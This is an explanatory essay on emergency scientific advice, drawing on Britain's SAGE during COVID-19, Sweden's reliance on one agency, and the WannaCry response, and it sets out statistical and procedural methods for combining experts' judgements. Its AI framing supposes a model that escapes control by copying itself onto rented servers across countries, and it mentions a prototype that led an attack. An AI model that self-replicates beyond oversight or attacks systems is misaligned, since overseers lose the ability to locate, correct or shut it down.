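The reactors and the well stayed in one place, and each had an owner the government could give orders to. A model that has copied itself onto rented computers could be in several countries at once, and officials might not know where all the copies are. The Coast Guard could order BP to submit its plans, while the main American agreement with AI companies is voluntary. In an AI emergency, officials would also have fewer chances to try something and undo it, because nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them, whereas BP could reopen the cap on the well.

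The largest difference between the oil spill and an AI emergency may be how much time experts have. Oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days, so Chu's scientists could spend the first few weeks learning about wells and still be there for the most important decision. An AI emergency could be over before a similar team had become familiar with the company's records.

An AI emergency might be easier to investigate than a nuclear accident in one respect. A company that still has the model and its records can repeat the events in an isolated test environment and let outside experts watch, whereas nobody could rerun the Fukushima accident with a second reactor.

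## What did COVID-19 and the WannaCry attack show about emergency advice?

COVID-19 showed that a government advised by hundreds of good scientists can still learn the most important facts too late, partly because nobody has asked the scientists the right question. Britain consulted a large group, though its first members came from a few familiar institutions, and Sweden relied mainly on one agency. Neither country's record shows which arrangement is better. In the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, a young researcher whom no official had contacted stopped the malware from spreading.

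### How SAGE works

In an emergency, British ministers get scientific advice through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. COBR, the government's emergency committee, normally activates SAGE, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser chairs it. Sir Patrick Vallance, who held that post in 2020, called a precautionary first meeting on 22 January. Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired with him because COVID-19 was a health emergency.

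The fullest account of SAGE's work comes from Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, counted 105 meetings in two years, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. SAGE has no permanent members, so the chairs invite whoever suits the emergency. Advice reached ministers in five steps:

1. Officials sent SAGE a question, at first through COBR's secretariat and from May 2020 through a taskforce in the Cabinet Office.
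2. Specialist groups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O compared epidemic models from several universities, SPI-B advised on behaviour, and NERVTAG, a health department committee, advised on new respiratory viruses.
3. Scientists debated the results at a SAGE meeting while officials from other departments listened.
4. The secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a single consensus statement, which the two chairs approved and sent around government.
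5. Vallance and Whitty briefed the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, in person and tried to describe the range of opinion around the central view.

SAGE participants had to declare any relevant business or personal interests, which the UK government published in its *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants' interests*. SAGE communicated with ministers through its two chairs, so Johnson mostly relied on them to tell him what hundreds of participants had concluded. The chairs said they agreed on nearly everything.

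### February and March 2020

| Date in 2020 | What SAGE thought | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | At worst, 80 per cent of people could catch the virus and 1 per cent of those would die | Published a plan on 3 March to contain the virus and then delay it |
| 10 March | Perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people in the UK had it, and the country was four to five weeks behind Italy | Told people with symptoms on 12 March to stay at home for seven days |
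| 13 March | Slow data had hidden some cases, so the epidemic was further along than SAGE had believed | Johnson's staff warned him that weekend that hospitals would be overwhelmed |
| 16 March | The country needed more social distancing as soon as possible | Asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact |
| 18 March | Schools should close as soon as practicable | Announced that schools would close |
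| 23 March | The virus was spreading faster than expected | Ordered a national lockdown |

The estimate often credited with changing the government's mind was close to what SAGE's assumptions already implied. On 16 March Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if nobody did anything about the virus. On 27 February SAGE had assumed that 80 per cent of people would catch the virus and 1 per cent of those would die, which means roughly 536,000 deaths in a population of 67 million.

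More importantly, the Imperial paper estimated that about 250,000 people would die under milder measures, such as isolating sick people and their households and shielding the old, even if every patient got treatment. At the peak, hospitals would need about eight times as many intensive care beds as they could provide. The team had recently doubled its estimate of the demand for intensive care, using data from Italy and Britain.

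John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the modelling group SPI-M-O had been slow to study a lockdown in early March because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers had not told the scientists which options were open, so the scientists guessed. As a result, ministers lacked detailed estimates for the option they eventually chose.

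The observers were useful. Ben Warner, a data scientist on Johnson's staff, had been listening to SAGE meetings since 20 February and helped raise the alarm in Downing Street on the weekend of 14 March. He understood the models and could speak to the Prime Minister's other advisers without waiting for the minutes.

Hallett linked the delay in ordering the lockdown to about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025). That estimate also comes from a model, and it depends on an assumption about how people would have behaved if the order had come earlier. Many were already staying at home by 23 March. But infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay was bound to lead to many more deaths.

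### Who SAGE heard from

Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants with the secretariat, without a systematic process for making the group diverse. Vallance admitted a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that people from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, which made its advice less robust than it could have been. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said there had been no time for a proper search, and that only people who could get away from their jobs and homes could contribute much. The government later funded cover for participants' teaching at the worst-affected universities, according to its *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*.

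Hallett recommended a register of experts willing to advise in many kinds of emergency, refreshed through open calls for applications. Whitty had warned that inviting every group with a claim to attend would make SAGE "impossibly large" and leave less time to debate the science. A register largely avoids this problem because it widens the pool of experts without adding people to the meeting. It would also help SAGE avoid inviting the wrong person. SAGE's early invitations for Wales went to Peter Halligan, the Welsh chief scientific adviser, who did not attend because health was outside his job. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser on health, asked for access and first attended on 11 February.

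Critics also objected to the consensus minutes. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued that they left out minority views and so gave ministers too few options. Whitty accepted this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that ministers could hear about disagreements in briefings and from the officials who observed the meetings. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, made the best case for consensus. He said that if advisers gave the Prime Minister several conflicting opinions, the Prime Minister would ask which one to believe and end up deciding on one person's view.

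Hallett sided mostly with Van-Tam. She thought the process worked well on balance, but that the minutes should record how confident the group was, why it was uncertain and a range of options. SAGE had graded its confidence only occasionally. She accepted an estimate that reaching consensus took at most two days and judged the delay worthwhile. That may be right for most of the pandemic, but infections that double every three or four days grow by about 40 to 60 per cent in two days. In mid-March 2020, an early warning marked "provisional" would have been worth sending.

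Recording dissent would not have corrected every mistake, because when everyone in a meeting agrees, only someone from outside can object. On 13 March SAGE was unanimous that completely suppressing the virus would lead to a second peak when the measures ended. This forecast was reasonable, and Britain did have a second wave. But it was a weak argument against suppression, because a delay would give hospitals time to prepare and researchers time to develop treatments and vaccines.

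Few outsiders could do so, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until late May 2020. A submission defending SAGE, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), argued that openness was the best protection against groupthink. If so, SAGE lacked that protection in the weeks when it mattered most. By the end of April 2021, however, the government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*.

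Johnson later sought dissent, holding a "challenge" meeting on 20 September 2020 with scientists who disagreed with SAGE, along with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The next day SAGE recommended considering an immediate short lockdown. Johnson rejected the idea, and England's second lockdown did not begin until 5 November. Nobody can say how much the meeting influenced him, because the Treasury and many of his own MPs also opposed new restrictions. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, a 2022 journal article, argues that the government failed at critical times to take enough account of the evidence. This criticism fits the autumn better than early March, when ministers were mostly following SAGE's advice and that advice was late.

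### What ministers asked, and what they understood

Many of the questions SAGE received were poor. Vallance said that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Other questions were too vague. Departments also went straight to the specialist groups, sometimes with deadlines that Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on the environment, called "almost impossible". Whitty thought that senior scientists and policymakers should have sorted all requests in one place from the start. The government set up a system for sorting requests in the summer of 2020.

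The scientists seldom heard what happened to their advice. James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, said its advice often seemed to disappear into "a black hole". Vallance and Whitty deliberately did not report ministers' discussions back to SAGE. This helped protect the scientists from political pressure, but it also meant they could not learn which advice had been useful or whether ministers had understood it.

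Ministers sometimes did not understand the scientific advice. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson struggled with doubling times and with the difference between relative and absolute risk, though he told the Inquiry that this was not unique to Johnson. A more consequential confusion was between forecasts, which predict what will happen, and scenarios, which explore what could happen under stated assumptions. In October 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown publicly. When one of those scenarios, of 4,000 deaths a day, did not come true, newspapers attacked the modellers.

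Ministers also said they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase suggested that science alone was enough to decide when to close schools, and it let ministers avoid responsibility for choices that also depended on money, politics and values.

SAGE did not advise on economics, which was mainly the Treasury's job, and no comparable group of outside economists published its advice. Hallett found that the advice lacked proper economic and social modelling, as Prime Minister Keir Starmer acknowledged in a written statement in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025). She also wanted the government to be as open about other technical advice as about scientific advice, according to the Inquiry's summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Without comparable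 economic estimates, Johnson had to weigh detailed infection figures against rough impressions of the harm to jobs and schooling.

In its formal response to Hallett, the UK government accepted that its predecessors had failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy "in a transparent, methodical way". In response to her earlier report on preparedness, it had already proposed giving scientific advisory groups more freedom to set their own agendas and arranging feedback between experts and officials. Greater freedom over agendas would make it easier for modellers to study a lockdown before anyone asked them to.

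### Northern Ireland's missing adviser

Northern Ireland shows what can happen when advice depends on very few people. Ian Young, the chief scientific adviser to its health department, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020, almost exactly when governments had to make their most important decisions. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for its ministers until Young set one up on 27 April. Hallett concluded that Northern Ireland's own scientific advice had to wait for Young to return.

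After Young returned, he and the chief medical officer, Sir Michael McBride, largely controlled what scientific advice reached ministers. Michelle O'Neill, the deputy First Minister, said she still did not know whether the two men had been interpreting SAGE's advice or relaying the views of their British counterparts. But ministers apparently never asked for the papers. McBride said small governments have too many "single critical points of failure". Hallett added that they have very few people who can challenge an adviser.

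### Sweden and Anders Tegnell

Sweden has about ten million people and plenty of epidemiologists, but it concentrated pandemic advice in its Public Health Agency. Swedish ministers traditionally leave expert agencies to work independently, and cannot tell them how to decide individual cases. Tegnell worked for the agency and appeared at its frequent press conferences, so people in Sweden and abroad came to see the policy as his. But the agency's director-general, Johan Carlson, was formally responsible for its judgements.

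Sweden's public health agency preferred giving the public advice to issuing orders. Sweden kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open in the spring of 2020, although it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. In April, 22 Swedish researchers wrote in the newspaper Dagens Nyheter that the agency was failing and that politicians should step in, but the government continued to rely on the agency.

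In June 2020 the government appointed an independent Corona Commission, chaired by Mats Melin, a former senior judge. Its final report in February 2022 concluded that relying mainly on voluntary measures had been fundamentally right and had left people with more freedom than in many countries. But it found that Sweden should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, including temporarily closing some indoor venues. It also criticised the agency's long reluctance to recommend face masks.

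The Commission thought the government had relied too exclusively on the agency, whose assessments were ultimately the responsibility of one person, the director-general. It considered this an unsatisfactory way to make decisions in a serious crisis. It thought ministers should have taken the lead and had enough other advice to question the agency.

Denmark's Prime Minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a lockdown on 11 March 2020 that went further than her health authority had recommended. She knew the science was not settled, but said that waiting for proof would be too dangerous.

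The evidence on deaths supports neither Sweden's strongest critics nor its strongest admirers. By the end of 2020, its recorded death rate from COVID-19 was roughly ten times that of Norway or Finland. Sweden looks better over a longer period. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that, across 2020 and 2021, annual deaths per 100,000 people exceeded the number expected from earlier years by about 56 in Sweden, compared with 109 in the United Kingdom, 32 in Denmark and about zero in Norway.

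Such estimates depend on how many deaths statisticians would have expected without a pandemic. Sweden's figure rose to about 66 when the WHO changed its method for estimating expected deaths. Countries also differ in how many people live alone, how they run care homes and how early the virus arrived. Many people from Stockholm were on holiday in the Alps in late February, when the virus was spreading there. Swedes also changed their behaviour, even though the law allowed them to carry on as normal.

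Death rates, however accurately measured, could not isolate the effect of how Sweden organised its advice. Britain had far more advisers than Sweden and a much higher death rate, but that would be a poor reason to copy Sweden's reliance on one agency. The Commission had better evidence when it examined particular decisions, such as the delay over masks, where outside experts objected at the time and ministers deferred to the agency.

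### Marcus Hutchins and WannaCry

On Friday 12 May 2017, malware called WannaCry began locking files on computers around the world and demanding payment in bitcoin. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). In Britain it forced hospitals to cancel appointments and operations, and it cost the National Health Service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix in March for the flaw WannaCry exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

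Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old who worked for the American security company Kryptos Logic from his home in Devon, was on holiday that week. He got a copy of the malware from a friend and saw that it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about $11, a routine step that would let him count infected computers as they contacted his server.

Hutchins did not know that WannaCry checked this address before doing any damage. The malware shut down if the address responded, and otherwise went on to lock files and spread. For a few minutes he feared he had made things worse, because a colleague thought that registering the address had set off the attack. He then ran the malware twice on a test computer, and it locked the files only when the address was blocked. Another researcher, Darien Huss, had found the same thing independently.

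Hutchins was not on any government list of emergency advisers, but he had some connection to the government. He learned of the attack that afternoon from the many posts about it on an official platform where British companies and researchers share information about cyber threats. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had opened seven months earlier as part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran the platform.

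The centre's main contribution was to spread and use what Hutchins had found. It published his explanation on its website the next day and told organisations to make sure their computers could reach the address. Organisations needed this advice because a careful administrator would normally block a strange address that malware was contacting, which would switch WannaCry back on. Hutchins's server also recorded which computers were infected, which helped the authorities warn their owners.

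A normal vetting process might well have excluded Hutchins. In August 2017 the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over malware he had helped write when he was younger. He later pleaded guilty to two charges, and a judge sentenced him to time served. The NCSC did not need to establish that he was trustworthy before using his discovery, because any competent engineer could repeat his test in a few minutes. It would have needed to know much more about him before showing him secret intelligence or relying on a claim nobody else could check.

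The response worked less well for the hospitals. Some shut down their own systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice early enough. Wilkinson and colleagues write that more than 34 per cent of NHS trusts had their files locked. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted work at that share of trusts, but had infected fewer than half of those trusts. Much of the disruption therefore came from caution and poor communication, which finding a technical expert sooner would not have fixed.

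### Chatham House's lessons for AI

Wilkinson and colleagues compare WannaCry and COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 to work out what could lead to international rules after an AI crisis. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They think the response to WannaCry went fairly well because it was a narrow technical problem that experts could handle informally. The response to COVID-19 went badly, in their view, because the WHO was weak and governments disputed basic facts. The preparations they recommend include giving AI safety institutes such as AISI a formal role in a crisis.

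The comparison mostly measures success by the rules and institutions that followed, so it is less helpful on how to consult experts. SAGE existed before COVID-19, had respected members and could meet quickly, but it still did not give ministers a detailed model of a lockdown in time. Some of its habits even came from the lessons of the previous emergency, since Britain's swine flu review had recommended a single, unified statement of scientific advice ten years earlier. An existing institution saves time, but someone also has to ask it about options that seem politically impossible.

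WannaCry is also a single case with a lucky ending. Six weeks later, in June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread partly through the same flaw in Windows. The same network of experts was available but could do much less. Researchers found a file that could protect an individual computer, but no web address that would stop the attack everywhere, and NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

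Hutchins could help because copies of WannaCry were easy to get and anyone with the right skills could analyse one. An outsider could do something similar with an AI model whose weights are public. But if a company keeps the model's weights and records private, as OpenAI did with the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders have very little to examine. Governments would then have to get them access to that evidence before they could help.

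## When do several experts advise better than one?

Several experts advise better than one when they make different mistakes and each passes on what the others don't know. If they trained together, rely on the same data or work for the same company, each extra opinion adds little. One very good adviser can give better advice than a panel of ordinary ones, but leaders find it hard to tell in advance who is very good.

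### Why similar experts soon stop helping

Suppose a minister asks several experts how many computers an escaped AI model has reached. Each estimate will be too high or too low. Let s be the typical size of that error (its standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. If r is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, while if r is 1, they all make the same error. Experts with the same training, data or employer tend to be wrong in the same direction, which is called correlated error.

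The variance is the square of the typical error. To find the variance of the average of n estimates, add the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) terms for the errors that pairs of experts share, then divide by n²:

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

Suppose five experts each have s = 10. If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is 100/5 = 20, so its typical error is about 4.5. If r = 0.6, the variance is 100 × 3.4/5 = 68 and the typical error is about 8.2. Averaging therefore cuts a single expert's typical error by more than half in the first case, but by less than a fifth in the second.

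| Number of experts | Typical error if r = 0 | If r = 0.3 | If r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| No limit | 0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Each expert's error has a part that all the experts share and a part that is personal. Averaging cancels out the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. With r = 0.6, the shared part makes up 60 per cent of the variance. If one expert's typical error is 10, the variance is 100, so averaging any number of such experts cannot bring the typical error below the square root of 60, or about 7.7.

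Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With r = 0.6, five experts are worth about one and a half independent experts, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/r, or fewer than two.

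The minister would do better to add a sixth expert whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the other five. Even if this expert is no more accurate than the others, giving the new estimate the same weight as the average of the five reduces the typical error from 8.2 to about 6.5, well below what a thousand more experts of the original kind could achieve.

Experts in many fields make similar judgements. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations between judges of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, and suggests that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But these figures measure overall agreement, and two doctors who are usually right will usually agree. The formula uses the correlation between their errors, which could be much lower.

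There is no well-established figure for how strongly AI experts' errors are correlated. The correlation is probably quite strong, because many of the experts have worked at the same few companies and most learn about new models from the same published tests. If a company's safety report is wrong, everyone who relied on it is likely to be wrong in the same way.

### Voting on yes-or-no questions

Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a particular model carried out an attack. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how often a majority vote gets such questions right. Suppose five experts vote independently and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which has the probability

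10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the probability that the majority is right is about 0.84. If p = 0.4, the terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the probability is about 0.32. A majority vote is therefore more reliable than a single expert if each expert is usually right, but less reliable if each is usually wrong. Well-qualified experts can be wrong more often than right about a new technology if they all learned the same outdated rule about it.

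Under Condorcet's theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, majority decisions become more reliable as the group grows, and a very large group is almost certain to be right. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the claim that larger groups are more reliable but reject the claim that huge groups are infallible, which they trace to unjustified premises. They also argue that the theorem's two assumptions, voter independence and voter competence, are in basic tension.

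An example shows why the two assumptions are hard to combine. Suppose five experts all study the same company logs. There is an 80 per cent chance that the logs are sound, in which case each expert has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the logs are misleading, each expert has only a 30 per cent chance. Each expert is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right about 79 per cent of the time instead of 84. Even with a million experts, the majority would be right only about 80 per cent of the time, because it would almost certainly be wrong whenever the logs were misleading.

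### Groups that fail to share what they know

Psychologists have found that people in meetings often don't combine what they each know. Combining facts that none of them could put together alone should give a meeting an advantage over an average or a vote, which uses only one answer from each expert.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good ones and the other two had four each, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the attributes.

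In 18 groups, every member read all the information, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member learned only two of A's eight good points but all four of A's bad points. The four members together still had the complete list, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ, but only 18 per cent of these groups chose A. Discussion often made the initial error worse. In one version, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61 per cent of members before discussion to 75 per cent after it.

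Probability explains part of this. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to discuss the facts more thoroughly if their members disagreed at the start, so in one version they split the members' initial preferences between the two weaker candidates. Those groups chose A only 12 per cent of the time.

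*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had known and 0.32 for talking openly in general. On objective measures of performance, such as profits, the overall correlation was only 0.21. Groups also strongly tended to spend the discussion on what everyone already knew (a correlation of 0.69).

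The same meta-analysis found that teams shared more information when their members were similar. This is a problem for governments, because in an AI emergency the people with the most to tell each other may be an intelligence officer, a virologist and an engineer who have never met.

According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the crucial facts were scattered among the members. These experiments overstate how often groups fail, because the researchers deliberately arranged the facts to mislead each member. A real panel's scattered facts will sometimes all point the same way, but a leader cannot know beforehand whether they do.

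### What helps groups to share more

More motivation does not seem to be enough to make groups choose well. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members a common goal and paid them for good decisions, and most groups still chose the inferior option. Better discussion may not be enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people working alone partial information and then a written discussion that contained all the facts. These people still hardly ever found the best option. A leader who has heard one side privately may therefore misjudge the full evidence when it arrives.

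Changing the order of a meeting looks more promising. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment in which 40 per cent of groups found the best option if they discussed the facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7 per cent of groups that stated their preferences first. It also cites evidence that groups do better when members know who is the expert on what. A chair can arrange both with very little effort.

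An AI system may also be able to chair a discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring problem in an online chat. In 92 of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 52 of these 92 groups (57 per cent), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the model (33 per cent).

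Some of that improvement may have come from helping people agree rather than from bringing more facts into the discussion. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous. When the model wrote to each member privately, the groups did not reveal significantly more of the crucial facts, yet they did just as well as the groups where it addressed everyone. The study did not compare the model with a competent human chair. A government would have an extra reason for caution if the model came from the company whose system caused the emergency.

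### Structured elicitation with the IDEA protocol

Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting experts' judgements separately, with their uncertainty, before combining them. One well-known version is the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it. It works roughly as follows:

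1. The organisers write questions that have a definite answer, such as "How many rented servers held a copy of the model at noon on Tuesday?"
2. Each expert looks into the question alone and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two.
3. An analyst adjusts the ranges to a common level of confidence and shows everyone the answers without names.
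4. The experts discuss why their answers differ, with a facilitator. They compare evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they do not have to agree.
5. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
6. The analyst combines these, usually by taking a simple average.

The third step adjusts the ranges because experts give them with different levels of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 400 servers, and the expert is 60 per cent confident that the number is between 200 and 800. To turn this into an 80 per cent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 133 to 933. Without this step, an expert who gave a narrow range with little confidence would look more certain than one who gave a wide range with great confidence.

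The private first round stops the most senior person from setting everyone else's answer. It also gives an expert with an unusual answer a reason to explain it, which may bring out a fact that nobody else had. However, the protocol cannot remove errors that the experts brought with them, such as a mistake they all picked up from the same misleading report.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers divided 76 participants into eight groups, worked with them remotely and later checked their answers against the actual outcomes. A group's combined judgement was almost always more accurate than the judgements of its individual members, and discussion improved the estimates further. This is encouraging for emergencies, because the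 experts did not have to travel. But the participants had much longer than a minister would have in a crisis, and ecologists have studied reefs for decades, far longer than anyone has studied advanced AI.

### Giving more weight to experts who pass a test

A simple average gives careful and careless experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the Classical Model, which instead weights experts by how well they do on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows.

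For each question, every expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. Over 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest.

The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

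If the true answers to 20 questions are split two, eight, eight and two across an expert's four intervals, the expert's calibration score is about 0.62. An overconfident expert with a split of six, four, four and six would score about one in 700,000, because 12 of the 20 true answers fell outside that expert's ranges when only about two should have. Narrow ranges cannot make up for a calibration score that low.

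*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviewed 33 applications of expert elicitation between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, so a leader who picked one at random would usually have got someone who misjudged their own uncertainty. The weighted combination of the experts' judgements was more accurate and more informative overall than a simple average.

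The main criticism of this result is that the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which makes the method look better than it is. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes how researchers have tried to avoid this by setting the weights on some of the test questions and judging them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* did this for the 33 studies. Performance weighting beat a simple average in 26 of them on a measure that combined accuracy and information. It won because its ranges were narrower, although its statistical accuracy on the remaining questions was lower than that of the simple average.

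Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* also calls the method fairly demanding. Someone has to find test questions that resemble the real one. A person who is good at estimating known quantities may also be no better at predicting something new. For frontier AI, institutes such as AISI could use their own unpublished test results as questions. They would have to keep replacing the questions as models changed, and score the experts before an emergency started.

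In some studies, Cooke's method gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. It can therefore help find a good single adviser, using better evidence than reputation.

### How accurate AI experts' forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, produced the best-known evidence on AI forecasts. In 2022 it ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The low forecasts of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came from this tournament. In 2025 the institute scored the predictions that had come due. Across the Olympiad question and three others about AI tests, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 25 per cent, and the superforecasters 10 per cent.

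The specialists forecast AI progress more accurately, but both groups expected it to be much slower than it was. Across all the tournament's subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy about the near future was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run. A leader therefore cannot use experts' short-term forecasting records to decide which of them is right about a catastrophe.

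In 2025 the institute also started a panel that repeatedly asks a larger group of AI experts for forecasts. In a 2026 report, the institute concluded that recent test results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in about 2050 if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster said 2047. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since both groups had been wrong in the same direction before.

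These errors were correlated, so asking more members of either group would not have fixed them. A minister could correct for them by assuming that AI systems can do somewhat more than the experts think. The correction should be modest, because the four questions scored in 2025 all depended on the same burst of progress and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Forecasting a test score two years ahead is also a different skill from working out what a model did last night.

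### Multiple advocacy

Leaders need help choosing between policies as well as answers to factual questions, and averaging the experts' views is little use for choosing a policy. If half the advisers want to shut down a system and the others want to leave it running, shutting down half of it may be the worst option.

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a procedure for such choices called multiple advocacy. Advisers with rival views each argue their case before the leader, and a neutral official, whom George called the custodian, keeps the debate fair. George thought this would work only if the advisers had roughly equal information, staff, status and skill, the leader took part, and there was enough time for real debate.

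Besides chairing the meeting, the custodian lends analysts to any side that has too few and finds someone to argue for a serious but unpopular option if nobody is doing so. If all the advisers rely on the same assumption, the custodian gets an outsider to examine it. In 1942, a custodian could have sent Tizard's criticism of Lindemann's paper to Churchill himself.

Critics, beginning with the political scientist I. M. Destler in the same year, have pointed out drawbacks. Debate takes time, and the more people take part, the more likely someone is to leak. A more skilled speaker may win with a weaker argument. Representing both sides equally can also make a weak claim look credible. If 19 engineers think a system is unsafe and one thinks it is safe, a debate with one speaker on each side misleads the leader about the state of the evidence.

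It is also hard to keep the custodian neutral. George suggested giving the job to the president's national security adviser. Henry Kissinger, who held that post in 1972, was also Richard Nixon's most important adviser on foreign policy. An official who sees the president every day will have opinions, and the president will probably ask for them.

Experiments give the idea mixed support. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested something close to it by telling each member of a group to argue for a different candidate. These groups discussed more information, including more that only one member had known, but Nicholson and colleagues note that the groups' decisions were no better. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to attack the favoured option, made better decisions but had more personal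 conflict, which could make the decisions harder to carry out.

Advocates who believe what they say may be more useful than assigned critics. Nicholson and colleagues cite research in which a dissenting minority improved both the exchange of information and the decision. Colleagues easily discount a critic who was assigned the role. During the escalation of the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson's officials came to treat George Ball as if he were only playing devil's advocate, although he meant his objections.

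### The case for a single adviser

The simplest argument for a single adviser is speed. One person can answer a question in the time it takes to invite a panel. The extra accuracy of a panel may not be worth the wait, especially if its members think alike. In the earlier example, consulting five experts instead of one cuts the typical error only from 10 to 8.2 when the correlation between their errors is r = 0.6. If a model is copying itself to new computers every hour, an answer today with an error of 10 will often be more useful than an answer tomorrow with an error of 8.2.

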